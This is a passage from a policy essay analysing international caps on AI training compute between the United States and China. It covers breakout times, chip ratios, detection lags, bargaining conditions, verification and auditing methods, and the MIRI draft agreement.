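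A smaller target also shortens the head start, even though the ratio of chips stays at nine to one. At 10^26 FLOP, the stronger state finishes in three days, well before its rival notices, but the rival finishes 37 days later. Fast detection therefore matters more. If detection took 30 days instead of 14, the weaker state could break out first and finish a week ahead, so the agreement would no longer deter either side. Better algorithms would move the two states toward this situation over time by reducing the compute they need.

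Preparation time doesn't affect the stronger state's head start if both states need the same amount. But if the stronger state had secretly done a month of preparation and the weaker one had not, the head start would grow from 245 days to 275.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 245-day head start is based on the assumptions that both states use equally good methods, start from nothing and respond only by training. If the other state stole the finished model, the head start would end that day. The calculation also leaves out attacks on data centers.

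A less obvious assumption is that the weaker state has too few chips for a full-speed run. If extra chips stopped shortening a run at about a million, states with one million and nine million chips would both finish a run in 29 days. The head start would then fall to the 14-day lag, even though the ratio would still be nine to one. The larger state could use its other eight million chips to test more methods and run more copies of the finished model.

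*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar argument about China. It argues that national chip totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one developer's hands, which doesn't require parity, just as nuclear deterrence doesn't. It judged that China had enough chips to match a run on about 100,000 GPUs, the scale of xAI's site in Memphis, and could possibly keep pace up to 300,000 or 500,000. But it also expects that a single frontier model will need millions by 2030 if trends continue. The pessimists' arithmetic would apply again if the largest useful run needed more chips than China could gather in one place.

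### Whether finishing first is decisive

An eight-month head start matters only if the leading state can use it to do something its rival cannot later undo. Many people in power talk as if it could. "Whoever wins AI wins", President Trump said in September, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The usual argument is that a sufficiently capable model would speed up AI research, so the gap would grow after the first state finished.

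Fearon doubts that AI would bring the sort of shift in power that his 1995 argument requires. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people) would not let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or block every missile fired in return. The attacker couldn't test such an operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

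If Fearon is right, a war between the United States and China would remain extremely damaging, and in Powell's model states can ignore relative gains under that condition. Eight months also seems short for turning a model into a working missile shield or a fleet that can track submarines, because both require building hardware. But Fearon's argument is mainly about invasion and nuclear war. A state might use its head start to break into its rival's computer networks or take over its export markets, and nuclear weapons are a poor response to either.

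Leaders' beliefs about the technology may matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of an AI-enabled first strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns there that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its deterrent is about to fail. The political scientist Sarah Kreps sees most of the danger in the long period before general AI arrives, when neither side knows how close the other is, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. A cap would lengthen that period, but with inspections it would probably also reduce the uncertainty.

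The current American lead over China is some evidence that the calculated eight-month head start would not be decisive. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang, puts the American lead at six to nine months in models and roughly seven to one in computing. The calculated head start falls within the range for models. (At a ratio of seven to one, it would be 188 days, or about six months.) The United States has therefore had a lead of about this length without winning anything permanent. But this evidence is weak, because the cap is meant to keep both states from models much more capable than today's, and a lead might matter far more with those.

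The more powerful a government thinks the forbidden model would be, the more reason it has to want a cap, but also to fear a rival's head start. A government that considers AI an ordinary technology won't mind a rival's spare chips, but it will also see little reason to sign. The risk of losing control weakens this link somewhat. If the first state to finish would probably lose control of its own model, it would gain little by finishing first, so the stronger state has less reason to break out.

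### The same gap seen from Washington

Parrack, of the research organization Forethought, takes the nine-to-one ratio as support for restraint. Parrack accepts the safety case for slowing down and asks only whether it would put the United States at too great a disadvantage. Slowing down, or pacing, here means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by limiting the computing that companies use for it, while they continue to deploy AI to customers. Parrack concludes that the disadvantage seems tolerable, because America's real advantage is its lead of several years in computing, not its lead of a few months in research.

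More computing makes research faster, though not in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. This is close to the square root of 3.5, or 1.87. On a square-root rule, the American lab could match its counterpart's speed with about 29% of its computing and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack also suggests that the United States could increase its lead by using twice as much computing for research as China does, which by the same rule would make its research about 1.4 times as fast as China's.

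The remaining chips would run AI workers in the economy and, if necessary, the military. If both countries' AI were equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many workers as China. Parrack calls this ratio a rough minimum. If China had one unit of computing and the United States nine, and each put half a unit into research, China would have half a unit left for deployment and the United States eight and a half, a ratio of 17 to one.

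Parrack also doubts that slowing down would set labs back much. OpenAI has lost weeks or months because of failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these. Labs could also use a slowdown to protect themselves from spies. Parrack considers the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing model weights or copying methods.

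Parrack considers three ways in which the compute argument could fail:

- China might pool its computing while the United States could not.
- Export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down.
- The United States might lose its lead by accident and let China pull ahead.

Pooling matters because the 3.5-fold edge is between single labs. If Beijing combined the chips of three labs like the one in Parrack's comparison, the edge would fall to less than 1.2-fold, and the American lab's research speed would be only about 8% higher. Washington could pool chips too, but it would have to persuade or force rival companies to cooperate.

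The failure of export controls looks more serious, since the argument depends on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips, only about twice as much. A few years at that last ratio would bring China much closer, and a slowdown that the United States could accept with a nine-to-one lead might be too risky with a two-to-one lead.

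In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that today's gap between American and Chinese AI is a poor guide to the gap after a slowdown. China's capability comes partly from its own chips, researchers and data, and partly from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If the American share is large, slower American progress would slow China as well. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) is more dismissive of the worry that the United States would accidentally lose its lead, and argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread what Beijing can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led the United States in long-range missiles.

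Parrack's argument is about a unilateral US slowdown, but it applies even more easily to equal quotas, because the United States would keep its spare chips and China would have to slow down too. In the worked example, the United States would still finish 217 days ahead if China broke out first. With that lead, which China would not have, the United States would have no reason to break the agreement out of fear, which is one of the main reasons states break agreements.

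In a post on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic says that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States has defended its lead in computing. A bargaining argument for this is that a state losing a race has a reason to want it stopped, while one that has just caught up may prefer to continue. The argument works only if the losing state believes it would do better under the agreement than in the race.

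### How the offer looks from Beijing

Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay suggest that many people in China do not believe this. People Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the chip controls and other measures in the essay would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst, told the paper that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

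Official responses were similar. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". As well as alleging fearmongering, the foreign ministry warned that "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to frontier computing.

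Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, said in the state-run Global Times that a leader whose advantage is shrinking wants everybody else to go slower, and predicted that no company would really slow down itself (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). In the same article, Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, blamed American zero-sum thinking, the assumption that any country that gets ahead will push the others down. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Shengyu Liu, an engineer at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, compared Anthropic achieving advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu evidently thinks that finishing first could be decisive.

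Some in Beijing also see the history of arms control with the United States as a warning. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning to someone at a meeting in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to learn to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The other person replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

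These statements respond to an essay that combined a slowdown with chip controls, not to an offer of equal quotas, which nobody had made. The Global Times also picks experts who agree with its line. Beijing may be more interested in safety than the statements suggest. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA, says Xi wants a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models, but the two governments have not even agreed on which models to test and how. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

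It is also uncertain how much China's leaders fear an American head start. The Astral Codex Ten post equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years and argues that China has largely accepted such a lead. It says Beijing plans to follow closely and win by putting slightly worse AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government that expected superintelligence would be unlikely to accept reaching it a year or two late. If this is right, spare American chips may bother Beijing less than the pessimists assume, but a cap would also offer it less. The account rests partly on personal conversations, and the public anger of September 2026 is hard to reconcile with it.

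Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, take the Chinese objection seriously and draw a tougher conclusion from it. They argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, so the United States should aim for a mutual deal and be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get one. In their subtitle, they describe the exchange as trading throttling for pacing. The United States could throttle China by restricting the chips and chipmaking machines that China still gets from abroad.

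In such an exchange, pressure is useful because the United States can offer to stop it. If China expects to face the same chip controls after signing as before, as Amodei's plan implies, those controls give it no reason to sign.

### When a bargain still exists

A weaker state that refuses to sign faces a race, not the equal cap that pessimists tend to use for comparison. If both states in the example started training on the same day, the stronger would finish 231 days ahead. Under the cap, it would finish at most 245 days ahead, because of the 14-day detection lag. Signing therefore puts the weaker state at most 14 days further behind, but lets it avoid the race for as long as the stronger state complies. The stronger state also risks only 14 days, since its lead would shrink to 217 days if the weaker one cheated.

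On these numbers, both should sign. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

The result changes if the cap affects how fast the gap closes. China might expect to catch up in chips within ten years if the race continues, but fear that an agreement would lock in American export controls. By signing, it would then give up the parity it expected, and 14 days would badly understate that loss. The fear of permanent second place can therefore be reasonable even when China is far behind today. The United States could have the opposite fear, that China would spend the years of the cap building chip factories.

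Suppose the weaker state's stock grows from 111,000 chips to 333,000 while the stronger state's stays at a million. The weaker state's breakout time would fall to 87 days. The head start the stronger state could gain by cheating would drop from 245 days to 72, but its margin if the weaker state cheats would also drop, from 217 days to 44. Both fall by 173 days. Any change in the ratio of chips shifts both numbers equally, so one state loses as many days of safety as the other gains.

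A deal can still exist if the two states don't need the same thing. Let D be the longest head start that the weaker state could live with, and C the smallest margin that the stronger state insists on if the weaker one breaks out first. If L is the detection lag and G is the difference between their breakout times, both are satisfied when

G + L ≤ D and G − L ≥ C

A value of G can meet both conditions only if the weaker state's tolerance (D) exceeds the stronger state's required margin (C) by at least twice the detection lag (L).

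For example, the weaker state might tolerate a head start of 60 days, perhaps because it trusts its nuclear deterrent to hold for that long, while the stronger state insists only on not finishing second. With a detection lag of 14 days, both conditions are met if the breakout times differ by 14 to 46 days. If the stronger state has a million chips, its rival would then need between about 390,000 and 670,000. With a lag of 40 days, no ratio would satisfy both states. Faster detection hardly changes the head start at a ratio of nine to one, but when the two stockpiles are closer in size, it can determine whether any ratio is acceptable to both.

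At nine to one, the weaker state would have to tolerate 245 days. Fearon's doubts about AI and nuclear deterrence are one reason it might. If it doesn't, the stronger state has to let the gap narrow by giving up chips or allowing its rival to get more. Lifting controls in return for pacing would be one way to do that, and Washington would accept it more easily if it needed only a small margin instead of its current 217 days.

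Such an exchange would again depend on promises that either state could break. China could leave the agreement once it had the chips, and the United States could bring back the controls once China had slowed down. Fearon's reasoning suggests making the exchange in stages. If each shipment of chips, and each round of limits or inspections that China accepts in return, shifts the balance by only a few days, neither state gains much by taking its share and leaving. The stages would have to proceed faster than the technology improves, because an improvement in algorithms could change both breakout times by more than a shipment did.

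## The view that monitoring how chips are used is enough

An agreement on chip numbers might be unnecessary if each state could detect the other's breakout in time to respond. States could then tolerate spare capacity, and a training cap would need good inspectors more than smaller stockpiles. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* gives an optimistic version of this view, in which inspectors would identify the jobs that use the most compute and audit whether they are AI capabilities research.

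### Detecting and answering in time

Monitoring is enough if

detection lag + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time

Time to decide covers checking the evidence, consulting allies and choosing a response. Time to respond runs until the response has worked. A state could respond with sanctions, sabotage or an attack on the data centers, or it could train the same model itself.

Suppose the state with 111,000 chips breaks out and needs 260 days to train its model. The state with a million chips detects this after 14 days, takes 30 days to decide, and trains its own model in 29. It finishes on day 73, 187 days before the first state. Even if detection took 200 days, it would still finish first.

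If the state with a million chips breaks out instead, it finishes training on day 29. Its rival detects the breakout on day 14 and decides how to respond on day 44, 15 days after training ends. Instant detection would not help, because the decision alone takes 30 days, which is longer than the training run. Even if the rival decided in one day, it would have only two weeks before the run finished, far too little time to train anything. The same monitoring can therefore be enough for the state with a million chips but useless to its rival.

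The comfortable case also gets worse with time. If both stocks grow by 180% a year, as the AI Futures Project's model assumes, the weaker state's breakout time falls from 260 days to 93 after one year and 33 after two. Governments don't decide any faster, so the inequality stops holding after about 19 months.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gets a similar date from a different model. A leading country and a follower six months behind both pause, and at first the follower would need 12 months to catch up secretly. Compute doubles every six months during the pause, so by month 24 the follower would need only 5.74 months. As this time shrinks, deterring cheating requires more monitoring. The pause is worth keeping only while monitoring costs neither country more than it gains from the pause. In Gan's example, this limit comes in month 18.9, when catching up would take 6.89 months. Halving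 the cost of monitoring moves the limit to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, and the match with 19 months is a coincidence. The direction of the result is harder to dismiss, because chips keep accumulating while the agreement holds, and the AI Futures Project's own plan includes a five-year pause. Gan also finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Letting China have more chips in return for a slowdown would therefore make the monitors' job harder.

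### Open breakouts and secret ones

In an open breakout, a government expels the inspectors or switches its declared clusters to training while they watch. Its rival knows within hours or days. The outcome then depends on how many chips the government has and how fast the rival responds.

A state that trains on undeclared chips has fewer to use and needs longer, but its rival may not find out until the model is finished. A state could also disguise training as permitted work at a declared site, where inspectors see the chips but misread what they are being used for. Tests of sensors and audits help assess whether inspectors would catch disguised training, but detecting undeclared chips depends on how well outsiders can trace chips and find the buildings that house them.

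*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Chips are harder to locate than to trace to an owner, since the large sites that Epoch AI has identified house only about 15% of the chips.

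Satellites can find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. The cooling for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. These results are for sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out that a state could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried.

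By the earlier arithmetic, 10,000 hidden chips would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and 100,000 would take nine and a half months. Inspectors, spies and whistleblowers would have a fair chance of noticing something in that time. The hidden-chip problem is therefore manageable at today's frontier, but it gets much worse as algorithms improve. If 10^26 FLOP is enough, the smaller cluster needs nine and a half months and the larger one needs 29 days.

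### How the checks work

To count chips, each state first lists its AI data centers and the identifying number of every chip in them, and inspectors then check a random sample against the list. A small sample is enough. If 1% of the listed chips are missing, checking 300 at random will reveal a gap about 95% of the time, however large the site. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone is moving chips. Scher and Thiergart expect the first list to be the hard part, because nobody has kept a central record of the millions of chips already in use. Checking chips against the list also doesn't reveal any that were never listed.

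New chips are easier to track because they pass through few hands. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each company that tests, packages or ships a chip would record the transfer, and inspectors would then confirm that the chip was installed at a declared site. If a chip left one stage and never reached the next, the records would show a gap. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, because no state could build a frontier chip plant in secret. If every chip made after signing goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. This requires every country with such plants, including China, to let inspectors in.

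**Re-running declared work** tests whether an operator's records are true. During a permitted training run, the operator saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the code and data. It gives the verifier a cryptographic commitment to each file, a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but stops matching if anyone changes them. The verifier picks a few intervals at random. For each one, a data center that both states trust loads the earlier copy of the weights, repeats that stretch of training, compares the result with the later copy, and tells the verifier only whether they match.

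A match proves that the declared job took place, but the chips may have done other work too. The operator therefore has to add up the verified chip-hours and show that too few unverified ones remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The total is imprecise because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a job that needs 10^25 operations may take 1.5 × 10^25. If verifiers always allowed for the larger number, up to a third of the recorded work could be undeclared work.

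An operator might also split a large job into pieces that each look harmless. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud companies could detect customers doing this. That is less reassuring if the government that is cheating controls the cloud company.

**Telling inference from training** is the most important check for a cap that leaves civilian data centers running. One method makes large training runs impractical rather than detecting them. Engineers divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text to and from customers but not the updates that chips exchange during pretraining. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code. The slow connections might interfere with permitted work on images and video, and better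 methods of distributed training could make them less effective as a barrier. They may also do little to limit reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

Another method is to monitor the electric current supplied to a chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A program learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When hidden training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

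The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a million separately monitored chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and a real system would look for patterns across many chips. Still, a government could not treat each alarm as a breakout. Kimpson also found that the monitor can miss hidden training, with no sign that anything is wrong, if the operator was already training when the "permitted" work was recorded. An inspector would have to be present for the recording and know what code was running.

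Cryptography may eventually replace some of this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way for a company to prove that a response came from a particular model, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on AI development. The proofs would account only for the chips that produced the responses. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) points out that checking for permitted inference suits a complete halt to training. A cap that allows some training also requires proof that the training stayed within the limit, which is technically harder.

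### How ready they are

Scher and Thiergart rated these methods in November 2024. The times are for development and assume a serious effort.

| Check | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Guarded exits and perimeters | High | Under 2 years |
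| Comparing power use with recorded permitted work | High | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof processors that monitor or restrict chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

Two years later, most of this is still unavailable. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reports in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Until they are, governments that agreed to halt training would probably have to switch their data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to check. The field is growing, though. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May of more than 100 researchers and engineers working on methods such as sensors, re-running workloads and cryptographic proofs.

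*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of intense work. The time needed depends largely on where the checking hardware goes. If it has to be inside the AI chip, designers need years to develop it, rivals have to check that it contains no secret functions, and the new chips then have to replace the old ones. Separate devices, for instance on the network cables, might take as little as several months, and older factories could make them while both sides watched.

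Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that states can train across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly, which makes their optimism more convincing. Not everyone shares it, though, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that experts' estimates for checks built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

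Scher and Thiergart think verification is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon, because access can make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector who can read the code does not need sensor data to infer what it does. Koopmanschap and Barten add a cruder fallback for when monitors can't tell what a declared site is doing: its operator can cut the power, and inspectors can easily confirm that it is off. They consider the problems of declared sites and new chips solvable even when the forbidden run is small, and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

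### Company disclosures and a 6% error

The most detailed current proposal for auditing how chips are used comes from Larsen and Dean. They designed it for AI companies, but a treaty would need something similar. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used, who started the job and what model or data it involved. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor would check the result.

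*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs verified disclosures of how companies use their compute. Without them, a company could get around almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute.

Larsen and Dean concede that their basic version would not withstand companies with strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about work on outside computers and about capabilities research labeled as something else, which can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail, so the 6% is best treated as a design target.

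If 6% means a share of all the company's computing, a company under the proposed 15% cap on capabilities research might be using 21%, or two fifths more than allowed. That would weaken a slowdown without ruining it. For a breakout, the absolute number of chips matters more. The table shows how long a state would need if it put 6% of its chips into one secret run, assuming no preparation time and 40% utilization.

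| Total chips | 6% of them | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111,000 | 6,660 | 12 years | 14 months |
| 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 16 months | 48 days |
| 9,000,000 | 540,000 | 54 days | 5 days |

An auditing error that is harmless in a small stock of chips can hide enough chips for a breakout in a large one. Since 79,000 chips can complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a year, a 6% error keeps breakout time at a year or more only for states with up to about 1.3 million chips. A state with nine million would have to keep the error below 0.9% for the same breakout time. Equal auditing standards would therefore favor the state with more chips, just as equal quotas do.

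These times are probably underestimates, since a cheating state would have to collect its chips from many places without slowing the run. Repeated audits would also help to expose a diversion. The state with nine million chips would face about four disclosures during a 54-day run. Honest mistakes should partly cancel out over several disclosures, while a deliberate diversion would push every one in the same direction. An auditor who looked for that pattern might find it, but may not do so within 54 days.

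### What inspectors might learn

Checks that can detect cheating may also reveal too much other information. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement would leave both better off. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors who can see that a base holds no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. Often no level of inspection reveals enough to satisfy one side without endangering the other.

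Their model shows why some transparency is necessary. Leaving out a factor for impatience, a state complies without inspections if

[p + q(1 − p)] × S ≥ p × B − k

Here p is the chance that cheating succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the agreement can offer the state for complying, B is what success is worth compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, since success also reveals the cheating.

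Suppose p is 10%, B is 100, k is 1 and S is 20. The expected gain from cheating is then 9. If the rival detects 30% of attempts, the expected loss is 7.4, so the state cheats. If the rival detects 50%, the expected loss is 11, so the state complies. Inspections can raise q, but they may also give the rival an advantage in a war, and a large enough advantage would tempt the rival to break the agreement itself.

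Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count from outside. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons that each side could monitor on its own, though the superpowers accepted inspections in the few cases where they had little to hide.

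For AI, this history favors limits on things satellites can see, such as large data centers. A cap on how chips are used is harder to verify because satellites cannot show what a chip is computing. Data centers also hold unusually valuable secrets. If an inspector stole the weights of a frontier model, the stronger state could quickly lose its lead, yet its data centers are the ones its rival most needs to inspect. An essay in War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. States have less reason for restraint in a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly.

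Defenders of monitoring reply that AI inspections can reveal much less than a tour of a missile base. A current sensor has no access to the code, and the trusted data center reports only whether the files match. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors have less to see. This is a good answer in principle, but Scher and Thiergart call a data center that both governments trust with their secrets "a tall order". Until one exists, the substitute is an inspector reading code, which is the kind of access that Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse.

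### Warning without a response

Kimpson's three-second figure does not lengthen the breakout time. A cluster can switch from inference to training so quickly that even perfect monitoring of a state with a million chips would give its rival only a few weeks to respond.

The best reply is to make the switch to large training runs slower, since that lengthens the breakout time and faster detection doesn't. If a data center's groups of chips are joined only by slow connections, the operator has to rewire the building before a large run, in view of the cameras. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that stop working unless an international authority keeps renewing their license. A government that expelled the inspectors would then lose the use of its chips, at least until its engineers defeated the lock. The lock would need to be very good, because the engineers would have the chips in their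 possession and a national budget. Chips that can do inference but are very poor at training would also help, though some current inference chips can do both.

The other weak point is the government that receives the warning. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank critical of arms control, says the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. If so, deciding how to respond would take months or years. In the technical literature, Scher and Thiergart leave the response to a violation outside their scope, as do Koopmanschap and Barten, and Gan assumes that a government with timely evidence will restart its own development.

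Governments could agree in advance on how to respond to a breakout. For instance, the agreement might free one side from its cap as soon as the other expels inspectors. This would eliminate most of the time needed to decide on a response to an open breakout, where the facts are obvious. An automatic response to secret breakouts would be dangerous, because a sensor's false alarm could end the agreement by accident.

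The stronger state could respond adequately if it were free to train. The weaker state would still finish 231 days late, even if it detected the stronger state's run immediately and decided to respond at once. To be safe, it would need a way to stop that run, or an agreement that left the stronger state with fewer chips.

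## The view that chips and factories must be capped too

If a state with a million chips can train a forbidden model before its rival decides how to respond, the obvious remedy is to leave it with fewer chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals and found caps on chip production in only two, the package from Al Ramiah and colleagues and the draft agreement that MIRI researchers published in November 2025.

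### What the MIRI agreement requires

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would hold off superintelligence for decades if necessary. The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs need no approval. The 10^24 limit is about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and a thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP in the earlier examples.

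Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Inspectors would check how owners use the chips, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better chips, because otherwise the same facilities could do more every year.

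None of this reduces the number of chips. A state with a million of them in declared facilities could pass the 10^24 limit in about 42 minutes and reach 10^27 in 29 days. Chip production could also continue, except at plants that inspectors cannot monitor. One clause allows limits on yearly output, so that states could replace old chips and expand modestly without stockpiling for a breakout. But these limits are optional, and both the United States and China would have to vote for them, so either could refuse if it expected to outbuild the other. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lacked this clause.

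The draft is stricter about the machines that make chips. Selling them, even to another member, requires the consent of both governments. MIRI reasons that chips last only a few years but a factory keeps producing them, so a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. A state that withdraws has to give a year's notice and either hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or disable them. That would help if the state followed the procedure, but a state planning a breakout presumably would not. MIRI itself mentions North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

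MIRI also considered destroying the chips. It accepts that this would lengthen breakout times, but it thinks monitoring is feasible and doubts that the extra time is worth losing today's AI services. So even this draft, one of the most restrictive proposals, relies mainly on inspectors to prevent a breakout by a state with many chips.

### Why 16 chips

The limit of 16 applies to unmonitored clusters. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, five years to reach 10^24 and almost 5,000 years to reach 10^27. MIRI gives shorter times, 7.3 days for 10^22 and two years for 10^24, because it assumes the faster FP8 format and 50% utilization. On those assumptions, reaching 10^27 would still take 2,000 years.

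Critics say the limit is needlessly low. The largest known training runs, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, have not caused a catastrophe, and 16 H100s without FP8 would need about 1,980 years to match one. With 64 chips and algorithms ten times as efficient, it would still take about 50 years. A higher limit would spare some legitimate users. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts 16 H100s at about the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster, and they cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

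However, a tenfold improvement is a low guess. If the required compute kept falling threefold a year, it would fall tenfold in about two years. A developer who waited for better methods before starting could then match today's largest runs in 7.9 years with 16 chips, or in 6.6 years with 64. Quadrupling the limit would let the developer finish about 15 months sooner, and either limit would delay such a run for decades only if the restrictions on research worked.

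The exact number matters less for a single cluster than for many clusters working together. Small sites are the hardest to find, and a state could spread 100,000 chips over 6,250 legal-sized clusters and try to train on all of them at once. The draft counts clusters as one if they share fast connections or work on the same job, and it limits their total memory as well as their speed. But inspectors would have to find the clusters to apply those rules.

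### Stopping production, or dismantling it

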